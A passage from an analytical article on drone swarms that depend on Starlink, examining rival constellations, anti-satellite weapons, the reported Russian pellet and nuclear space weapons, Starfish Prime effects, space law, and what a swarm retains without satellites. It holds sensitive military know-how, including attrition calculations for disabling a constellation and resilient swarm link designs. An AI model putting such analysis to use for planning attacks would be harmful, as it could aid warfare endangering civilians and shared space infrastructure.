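Those 11 terminals would have to be on Ukraine's register and near the drones they were meant to disrupt. The operator could also limit each account's share of capacity or give military traffic priority. Ten drones' position messages need only 20 kilobits a second, so even a small reserved share would keep them going through while video degraded. Flooding is easier to stop than jamming, since the operator can suspend the accounts responsible as soon as it identifies them. The published calculations show that the attack is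 feasible on an unprotected network, but not that anyone has done this to Starlink or that its present defences would fail.

### Building a rival constellation

States that fear losing Starlink can build their own network, but doing so is slow and expensive, partly because low-orbit satellites do not stay above one country. In a constellation that serves Ukraine or western Russia around the clock, each satellite spends most of its time over oceans and other countries.

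Bureau 1440, which is building Russia's Rassvet satellite network, launched six test satellites in 2023 and 2024 and a first batch of 16 production satellites in March 2026. If the production satellites fly at 800 km and a drone's terminal has the same 110-degree view as the Starlink Mini, each satellite could serve terminals within about 920 km of the point beneath it, or roughly 0.5% of the Earth's surface. Sixteen well-spaced satellites would be in view of a given drone about 8% of the time, or two hours a day, in passes of less than five minutes.

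That is enough to send new coordinates but not to fly a long mission by video. Continuous coverage would need at least 190 satellites even if their coverage areas never overlapped, and in practice well over 200. Terminals that can connect to satellites closer to the horizon would need fewer of them, but hills and trees would block the signal more often. Russia also needs large numbers of small, cheap terminals, which SpaceX took several years to produce.

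China is building two networks, Guowang and Qianfan, each planned to have more than 10,000 satellites. At the end of 2025, each had little more than 100 in orbit. China has the factories and rockets to expand them, so it is likely to be the second country, after the United States, to control a dense constellation.

Europe already has a working low-orbit network, Eutelsat's OneWeb, with about 650 satellites at 1,200 km. Ukraine has reportedly used a terminal for European satellites in strikes on the Kerch bridge. In December 2024 the EU signed a contract for IRIS², a network of about 290 satellites, but it should enter service around 2030, too late to solve Ukraine's present problem.

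OneWeb owns its satellites but depends on others to launch them. In March 2022, Russia refused to launch OneWeb's next batch unless Britain sold its stake in the company and OneWeb promised that armed forces would not use the network. OneWeb then bought launches from India and from SpaceX, its main competitor. If a foreign launch provider refuses, such a network can keep running, but its owner can't replace satellites that fail.

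### What a second network protects against

A second network may remove the dependence or just duplicate it, depending on what stopped the first. The table covers only cases where the drones or their gateways already carry terminals for both networks.

| What stops the first network | Would a second, foreign-owned network help? | Would a nationally owned network help? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner restricts service | Yes, unless both owners object to the same mission | Yes |
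| A software failure | Yes | Yes |
| Hijacked management commands | Yes, if the two share no control system | Yes, if well protected |
| Too much traffic | Yes, it adds capacity | Yes |
| Jamming of the uplink | Partly, if both use the same band | Partly, for the same reason |
| Jamming of satellite navigation | Only if its terminals can do without it | Only if its terminals can do without it |

OneWeb's terminals use the same band as Starlink's, so a jammer built for Starlink might need only modest changes to attack OneWeb. It would also have fewer satellites to follow. Over Ukraine, about six OneWeb satellites would be within a field of view the size of a Starlink Mini's, compared with 20 to 60 Starlink satellites. Adding OneWeb as a second network would still help, because the enemy would need more dishes to jam both at once.

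An army that switches to another foreign owner's satellites still depends on a foreign government. Russian units that moved to Chinese satellites would depend on Beijing, as they already do for mesh modems and optical fibre. If Ukraine moved to European satellites, it would depend on governments that support it more firmly than Washington does at present, but they could also disagree with it about targets inside Russia.

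A second set of terminals adds political protection only to the extent that its owner decides independently of the first, just as backup links add little safety if they share a cause of failure. Ukraine probably has some of this protection, but not all of it, because European governments that fear for their own security guarantees might come under pressure to copy an American restriction.

The weight of a second terminal would also take up much of each attack drone's payload. The gateway design avoids this, because one gateway could carry a Starlink terminal and another a OneWeb terminal, both connected to the same mesh. The attack drones would need no extra equipment. OneWeb has less capacity, so the software would have to cut video sharply when it switched networks. If Starlink were restricted, the swarm would lose most of its live video but stay in contact with its operators, provided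 that the crew had bought, registered and tested the second terminal beforehand.

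## What anti-satellite weapons could do to a constellation

A second satellite network keeps a swarm connected if the owner of the first restricts service or its software fails. It may not help against anti-satellite weapons, because the most powerful ones would damage every network in low orbit. Most of the others destroy or disable one satellite at a time, which has little effect on a constellation of thousands.

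The Secure World Foundation, a US organisation that studies space security, groups anti-satellite weapons by technology. Its 2026 report covers 13 countries and five categories, according to GPS World's *SWF*: missiles launched from the ground, weapons already in orbit, directed energy (lasers and microwaves), electronic warfare and cyberattacks. The last two usually leave the satellites intact. The table groups the other three, along with pellet clouds and nuclear explosions, by how many satellites they can disable.

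| Weapon | Satellites affected | Speed | Public evidence | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile from the ground | One per hit | Minutes | Four countries have destroyed their own satellites | Debris |
| Satellite that approaches another | One at a time | Hours to weeks | Many close approaches, some with projectiles or gripping arms | Little, or debris if the target breaks up |
| Laser or microwave beam | One at a time | Seconds to minutes | Intelligence reports and official claims | Little |
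| Cloud of pellets | Many at similar heights | Unknown | Leaked intelligence findings only | All satellites and crews at those heights or below |
| Nuclear explosion | Most of low orbit | Days to weeks | Tests from 1958 to 1962 | Every country's satellites, perhaps power grids too |

### Weapons that hit one satellite

A missile fired from the ground can reach a satellite in low orbit within about ten minutes and destroy it by collision. The United States, Russia, China and India have all done this, but only to their own satellites, according to Schneider and Süß (2025) in *Russian Nuclear Weapons in Space?*, a study from the Berlin think tank SWP.

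The wreckage is dangerous to everyone. Russia's test in November 2021 left 1,700 pieces in low orbit, according to PISM's *Russia Working on New Space-Based Anti-Satellite Capabilities*, a Polish study. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) lists 6,904 catalogued pieces from the four countries' tests, and 2,773 of them are still in orbit. If a hundred hits each produced as many pieces as Russia's test, they would add 170,000. The real number would probably be lower because Starlink satellites are smaller than the one Russia destroyed, but even a third of 170,000 would be more than eight times the total from all tests so far.

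An attacker can also send up a satellite that moves alongside its target. A Soviet weapon of this kind, which destroyed itself near the target, was in service from 1978 to 1993, according to Stein (2026) in *Taking LEO Off the Board*. Russia has since fired projectiles from satellites, and China has moved one of its own dead satellites to a new orbit. The Space Review's *The successful development of Russia's counterspace activities in LEO and GEO* describes Russia's current Nivelir satellites, officially meant for observing other spacecraft, as weapons. Close approaches alone don't prove that a satellite is a weapon, because an inspection satellite has to make the same manoeuvres.

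The United States also has such weapons, or similar ones. In September 2026 it confirmed for the first time that it had weapons in orbit but did not explain how they work, according to the Associated Press' *US acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US Space Force reveals it has weapons in orbit at Pentagon conference* reports that the Air Force secretary would not say whether they physically damage their targets.

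Fuel limits how many Starlink satellites an attacking satellite could reach, because the constellation is spread over many differently oriented orbits. To tilt its orbit by 10 degrees at a height of 550 km, a satellite must change its velocity by about 1.3 km/s, which would use up much or all of the fuel on most satellites.

Lasers leave no debris. A weak laser can dazzle a reconnaissance satellite's camera, but a communication satellite does not need a camera to relay a drone's video. To disable a communication satellite, a laser would have to damage its solar panels or overheat its electronics. High-power microwaves could overload the electronics. Nobody has publicly shown either method disabling a working communication satellite.

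The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) says China already has several ground lasers that can damage satellites in low orbit. It also expects that China could put directed-energy weapons in orbit by the end of the decade (Altman, 2026, *U.S. Intel Warns China's Space-Based Directed Energy Weapons Could Soon Threaten Satellites*). A Chinese military commentator quoted by state media replied that Washington was exaggerating the threat to justify its own build-up (Deng, 2026, *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats*). The DIA has an interest in being heard when Congress sets budgets, but the commentator did not deny that the lasers exist.

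### How many satellites an attacker would have to destroy

Suppose that a constellation has 11,000 satellites and that 70 of them are high enough above a user's horizon to be usable. An attacker destroys 100 at random, without a single miss. The average number in view is now

70 × 10,900 / 11,000 ≈ 69

To bring the average down to one, the attacker has to destroy 69 of every 70 satellites, or more than 10,800 in total. A laser that needed one minute for each would have to fire continuously for seven and a half days, in clear weather and with a target always in range.

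With an average of one satellite in view, service would be intermittent. If the surviving satellites are scattered at random, a user would have none in view about 37% of the time. On the same assumption, about 720 satellites would keep at least one in view 99% of the time. A link that carries only orders and positions could therefore survive the loss of more than 93% of the constellation.

Choosing the targets carefully would not help much. If an attacker destroyed all 70 satellites above a battlefield at once, the next one would come into view within seconds, because satellites in low orbit are always moving. Within about five minutes the sky would be nearly full again. A drone chasing a moving truck might miss it during those minutes, but the attacker would have used 70 missiles to protect that truck.

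The owner can also launch replacements. One Falcon 9 rocket carries more than 20 Starlink satellites, so SpaceX could replace 100 lost satellites with about five launches. According to an article in the Russian defence ministry's journal, cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Rumors Spread of Russia's Prospective Use of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space*, an attack has to destroy satellites faster than Western companies can replace them. Missiles that hit one satellite each can't do that, which is one reason for interest in weapons that disable many at once.

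### Capacity, ground stations and large satellites

Video would fail long before the last satellite disappeared from view. If 70 satellites in view can each receive 8 gigabits a second and serve only Ukraine, and all 200,000 terminals there transmit together, each terminal gets 2.8 megabits a second. If the attacker destroys 90% of the satellites, seven remain in view and each terminal gets 0.28 megabits a second, which is far too little for a 5-megabit video stream but enough for position messages from 140 drones. The real figures would differ because terminals seldom all transmit at once and the satellites also serve other countries, but capacity would still fall in proportion to the number of satellites.

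Obstacles would also interrupt the link more often, as they did when the constellation was smaller. With seven satellites in view instead of 70, a drone that banked or flew past a wood would often have no other satellite to switch to.

An attacker might do better to target the network's sites on the ground. A few cruise missiles could destroy Starlink's point of presence in Sofia, for example. The network could send traffic through other sites, so users might lose service only briefly, but each lost site would leave more traffic for the rest. The obstacle to such a strike is political, because Bulgaria belongs to NATO and bombing a building in Sofia could start a much larger war than destroying a satellite. Hackers can also attack ground sites remotely. In 2007 and 2008, Schneider and Süß write, hackers broke into a ground station in Svalbard, Norway, and gained enough access to move US satellites,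 but chose not to.

A single geostationary satellite, by contrast, may serve a whole region, so one hit can end service there until the operator moves a spare into position or builds and launches a replacement, which can take years. A missile needs about five hours to reach that orbit, which would give the operator some warning, but a hostile satellite already nearby could act much faster.

Russia's two Luch satellites have approached other satellites in geostationary orbit without explanation since the mid-2010s, according to Pultarova and Choi (2026) in *Will Russia Attack the Starlink Constellation?*. European authorities think the Luch satellites may have been intercepting communications. Chinese satellites are also making increasingly sophisticated approaches there, according to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*. If an army moved its drones from Starlink to a few large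 satellites to escape SpaceX's control, weapons that attack one satellite at a time would therefore become useful again.

### The reported pellet weapon

In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that two intelligence services from NATO countries suspected Russia of developing a weapon against whole groups of Starlink satellites (Leicester, 2025, *Intelligence agencies suspect Russia is developing anti-satellite weapon to target Starlink service*). The weapon, which the services call "zone-effect", would release hundreds of thousands of dense, millimetre-sized pellets into Starlink's orbits. Their findings did not include a date or any evidence of a test, although an official said development was under way. The Associated Press saw the findings but could not verify them.

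Specialists who had not seen the findings were doubtful. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation said, "I don't buy it." She thought the work might be an experiment by scientists hoping for government money, and said that people sometimes promote such threats to justify spending on their own weapons. Brigadier General Christopher Horner, who commands Canada's military space division, had not been briefed on such a weapon but called it "not implausible". He reasoned that if Russia was willing to develop a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, something slightly less extreme would not be surprising.

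A rough calculation supports some of the doubt. If 300,000 pellets spread evenly between heights of 500 and 600 km, a satellite there would have about a 2% to 10% chance of being hit in a year, depending on its size. Across 11,000 satellites, that is about 250 to 1,100 hits a year, and not every hit would disable a satellite. SpaceX could probably replace losses at that rate. The pellets would be closer together at first, so early losses could be higher, but the findings do not show that the weapon could disable Starlink quickly.

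It could seriously damage others in the meantime. Clayton Swope, a space security specialist at CSIS, expects solar panels to take most of the damage, which could be enough to put a satellite out of service. As the thin upper air slowed the pellets, they would sink through the altitudes where the Chinese and International Space Stations fly. They would be too small for radar to track, so crews and operators could not steer around them. Swope suggested that Russia might find the weapon more useful to threaten with than to use.

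### Cosmos 2553 and Sputnik-S

The evidence for a Russian nuclear programme is stronger than the evidence for the pellets, though most of it still comes from intelligence agencies. It centres on Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 into an orbit about 2,000 km up that no other working spacecraft used. Russia said it was testing how electronics withstand radiation. According to *FAQ* (Samson, Walton and Brett, 2025), a Secure World Foundation briefing, the US State Department replied that radiation there is higher than in most low orbits but too weak for the accelerated tests Russia described. Some outside experts thought the satellite's main purpose might be observing the Earth.

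US agencies do not think Cosmos 2553 itself carries a nuclear weapon. Schneider and Süß write that American media reported it carries a dummy warhead. In 2024 the DIA assessed that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a real nuclear weapon. In 2026 the agency reported that such a weapon could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites, according to David (2026) in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*.

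On 23 November 2026, three German media organisations reported that Russia built a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S several years ago, keeps it near Moscow and could launch it within 60 days. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) describes Sputnik-S as the operational version of Cosmos 2553. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports part of a propaganda campaign. According to Cook's *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (2026), the German government declined to confirm the reports but said it took them "very seriously".

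It is unclear how likely a launch is. The German stories variously say that Russia "could" launch the satellite, that Western services assume it intends to, and that it "apparently plans" to. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, points out that these are different judgements and that the reporters did not keep the wording of the original warnings. The warnings date from early November, so the 60 days run until early January 2027. The lack of a launch by then would not prove that the satellite doesn't exist.

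Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, thinks the evidence that anything nuclear is planned is "extremely thin". He told Newsweek that a weapon kept in orbit is not the best way to cause such an explosion (Cole, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*). A long-range missile could carry a warhead to the same height, and every nuclear-armed state already has suitable missiles. This is a good reason to doubt that Russia needs Sputnik-S, but the explosion would do the same damage to satellites either way.

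### Starfish Prime and the slow failure of satellites

On 9 July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 km above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. It darkened streetlights in Hawaii, 1,400 km away. It also disabled at least six satellites, about a third of those then working, but most of them did not fail at once. The damage built up roughly as follows:

1. Radioactive debris from the bomb released fast electrons.
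2. The Earth's magnetic field trapped many of them. They bounced back and forth between the northern and southern hemispheres while drifting around the planet, and formed an artificial radiation belt.
3. Satellites whose orbits crossed the belt passed through it again and again.
4. Each pass added to the radiation dose in their electronics and solar panels, until they failed.

The belt also damaged satellites launched after the test. Telstar 1, which relayed the first live television pictures across the Atlantic, went up the next day and began to fail that November.

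*Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) models what a one-megaton explosion would do to the 13,306 satellites in low orbit in January 2026. In the model, X-rays from the explosion disable 2.9% of the satellites, and the trapped electrons disable most of the rest within a week. The table applies these rates to the earlier example, in which a user has 70 satellites in view.

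| Time after the explosion | Satellites disabled | Average number in view | Time with none in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2.9% | 68 | Almost none |
| 1 day | 25% | 53 | Almost none |
| 3 days | 78% | 15 | Almost none |
| 7 days | 98% | 1.4 | 25% |
| 15 days | 99.4% | 0.4 | 66% |

One explosion would therefore disable as many satellites as more than 10,000 accurate missiles. Petersen and colleagues assumed that every satellite has the same shielding and fails at the same radiation dose, but real satellites vary. When they tripled the dose a satellite could survive, 72% failed within a week and 97% within 15 days. They also chose conditions that produce an especially intense radiation belt, so an explosion under other conditions could do much less harm. The model is good evidence that thousands of satellites could fail within weeks, but the dates in the table depend heavily on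 its assumptions.

Estimates of the immediate damage differ too. Schneider and Süß cite a US government study in which an explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons immediately affects 5 to 10% of all satellites. In the newer model, a bomb at least 50 times as powerful disables fewer. The older study may have counted satellites that received extra radiation but kept working.

Dead satellites would then be a hazard, because they can't steer away from one another. In the model, there are about 19 collisions in the first year, compared with one in a normal year. Air resistance gradually removes many of the dead satellites, especially the lower ones, but about 2,100 are still in orbit after ten years.

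Replacing the constellation might have to wait for the radiation to fade. Samson and colleagues say trapped particles would take nearly 300 days to disperse in low orbit, with the greatest risk in the first 10 to 20 days. Petersen and colleagues note that electrons from Starfish Prime lasted several years. Schneider and Süß report that the US government assumes low orbit would be unusable for a year, which they say experts consider optimistic. The wait would depend partly on how much radiation the owner would accept. An army at war might launch satellites that would last only six months, even though they would be a poor investment for an internet company.

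Manufacturers can protect satellites better by adding shielding. Shielding against an electromagnetic pulse, the burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion, adds an estimated 5 to 10% to a satellite's price, and shielding against radiation adds weight. The US military pays for both on its own satellites, but commercial owners mostly don't. Because Starshield runs on the Starlink constellation, an attack that disabled the constellation would probably cut off Ukraine's military and civilian services together.

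### Whether anyone would accept the damage

Weapons that clear out low orbit also harm their owner, and this is the strongest restraint on their use. Russia has satellites and cosmonauts there. China, Russia's most important partner, has a space station and is building two constellations of its own. Samson thinks Russia would use a nuclear weapon in orbit only in a "Hitler in a bunker" situation, in which Vladimir Putin was about to lose power and wanted to take everyone else with him. The record so far is consistent with her view. Breaking Defense's *Counterspace capabilities advancing around the globe* (2025) cites the Secure World Foundation's finding that armed forces at war were using only non-destructive means against satellites.

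But Russia would lose less than its opponents. It no longer has access to Starlink, and its own constellation is still small, while Ukraine's strikes behind the front and many US military plans depend on satellites in low orbit. Stein reviewed articles in the Russian defence ministry's journal and found serious discussion of destroying Western commercial satellites, their control centres and supporting infrastructure. He thinks that in a major war Russia's leaders might decide to give up low orbit altogether, particularly if the United States puts missile interceptors there.

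Journal articles are weak evidence of what a government will do, because officers everywhere write about options their leaders never choose. They do show that people in Moscow know the self-harm argument and still discuss such attacks. General Stephen Whiting, head of US Space Command, said in April 2026 that Russia was thinking about putting a nuclear weapon in orbit, according to Washington Examiner's *Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns* (2026). An Atlantic Council report, quoted in ISS Tracker's *U.S. vulnerable to Russian escalation in space, new report warns*, finds it "highly plausible" that Russia would consider nuclear or debris-making attacks in a conflict with the United States.

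The attacker also risks retaliation. Schneider and Süß expect sanctions or cyberattacks if an explosion destroyed only a few commercial satellites, but they consider even a limited nuclear response possible if it left the United States partly unable to detect or respond to a nuclear attack. An attacker could hardly be sure of keeping the damage below that level, because when a weapon disables satellites over several weeks, nobody can tell on the first day how many will be lost.

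Russia has little reason to use anti-satellite weapons for the war in Ukraine alone. It can protect a depot by jamming the uplink around it, without damaging a Chinese satellite or risking war with the United States. A constellation's owner would have more reason to worry if Russia were already fighting NATO, or if the Russian government were close to collapse.

### Lawful targets and the Outer Space Treaty

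Russian diplomats said in 2022 that satellites with both civilian and military uses could be legitimate targets for retaliation. The law of armed conflict partly supports this claim, because a civilian object becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A Starlink satellite that carries video from an attack drone could well meet that test, whoever owns it.

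The same satellite may be serving a hospital in another country a few minutes later. An attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians, and the law forbids attacks that can't be directed at a specific military target. Aiming a laser or missile at one satellite might be lawful, though the debris from a missile would make the attack harder to justify. A nuclear explosion that disabled nearly every satellite in low orbit would be very difficult to justify, even if every Starlink satellite counted as a military target.

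Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons or "any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit. Russia is a party, so launching Sputnik-S with a nuclear warhead would break the treaty even if the weapon never went off. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty separately forbids nuclear explosions in space. Conventional weapons in orbit are generally allowed, so the US announcement in September was not in itself a breach.

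In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution, sponsored by the United States and Japan, that reaffirmed the treaty's ban and urged states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. China abstained and the other 13 members voted in favour. Russia then proposed a ban on all weapons in space, which failed with seven votes on each side. That December the General Assembly adopted a resolution similar to the vetoed one, by 167 votes to 4. Russia argues for a wider ban, but its veto is hard to reconcile with its statement that it has no plans to put nuclear weapons in orbit, because a state without such plans would have lost nothing by accepting the resolution.

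It is less clear whether the treaty covers pellets. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Nuclear* (2026), by the lawyer Louisa Handel-Mazzetti, argues that it does. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, but a 1948 UN definition includes future weapons with destructive effects comparable to those of an atomic bomb. She argues that a pellet cloud could have such effects in space. One could object that the other weapons in that definition kill large numbers of people, while pellets would mainly wreck machines. Her reading fits the treaty's purpose, but Russia would be unlikely to accept it.

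The treaty also has a gap, however "mass destruction" is interpreted. It forbids placing such weapons in orbit, which does not cover a missile that only passes through space. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union deployed a nuclear weapon designed to fly part of the way around the Earth, and the United States accepted that the ban did not apply to less than a full orbit. A nuclear or pellet weapon on a missile could likewise fall outside the ban until it went off.

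### What a swarm keeps

If a nuclear weapon exploded in orbit, a swarm already in the air would probably still have a working satellite link for the rest of its flight. About 97% of satellites survive the first moments in the model, and a small attack drone flies for less than an hour. The electromagnetic pulse is the more immediate danger. It could damage power grids over much of a continent and shut down phone masts and ground stations there. The explosion would also disturb the ionosphere, so shortwave radio could fail when crews needed it as a fallback.

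The satellite link would become unreliable within days. If the crews had other links ready, they would have some time to change over.

| What the swarm needs | If the constellation is lost | If navigation satellites are lost too |
|---|---|---|
| New orders and live video | Only by ground radio, relay drones, phone masts or fibre | The same, but antennas that aim by GPS may lose the drone |
| Messages between drones | The mesh still works | Radios that take their time from GPS may not reconnect after a break |
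| Finding the target area | Satellite navigation still works | Cameras and stored images, or motion sensors that drift |
| Dividing up targets | Works over the mesh | Works if the drones agree on where the targets are |
| Target lock | Works | Works |

Without the constellation, a swarm that uses gateway drones loses contact with its operators, but its drones can still communicate with each other. If every drone instead sends its messages through its own satellite terminal, with no mesh, the drones lose contact with each other as well. In both designs, the distance at which operators can steer drones by live video falls from hundreds of kilometres to the few tens that ground radio can reach, unless they have relays.

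A nuclear explosion in low orbit might not disable navigation satellites. GPS satellites are about 20,000 km up, and Samson and colleagues think it plausible that they have some protection against nuclear effects, because GPS began as a military system. Russia's navigation satellites, GLONASS, orbit at nearly the same height. An explosion at that height would endanger the signals that most of Russia's Geran drones use to find their targets, so Russia has more to lose from attacking navigation satellites than from attacking Starlink. It can also already jam GPS in the areas that matter to it.

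If the navigation signals did disappear, a swarm could drift off course while its drones stayed in contact. Drones in the same wind drift in roughly the same direction, so their positions relative to one another would stay nearly correct. They could hold formation and assign targets over the mesh, but all arrive several kilometres from those targets.
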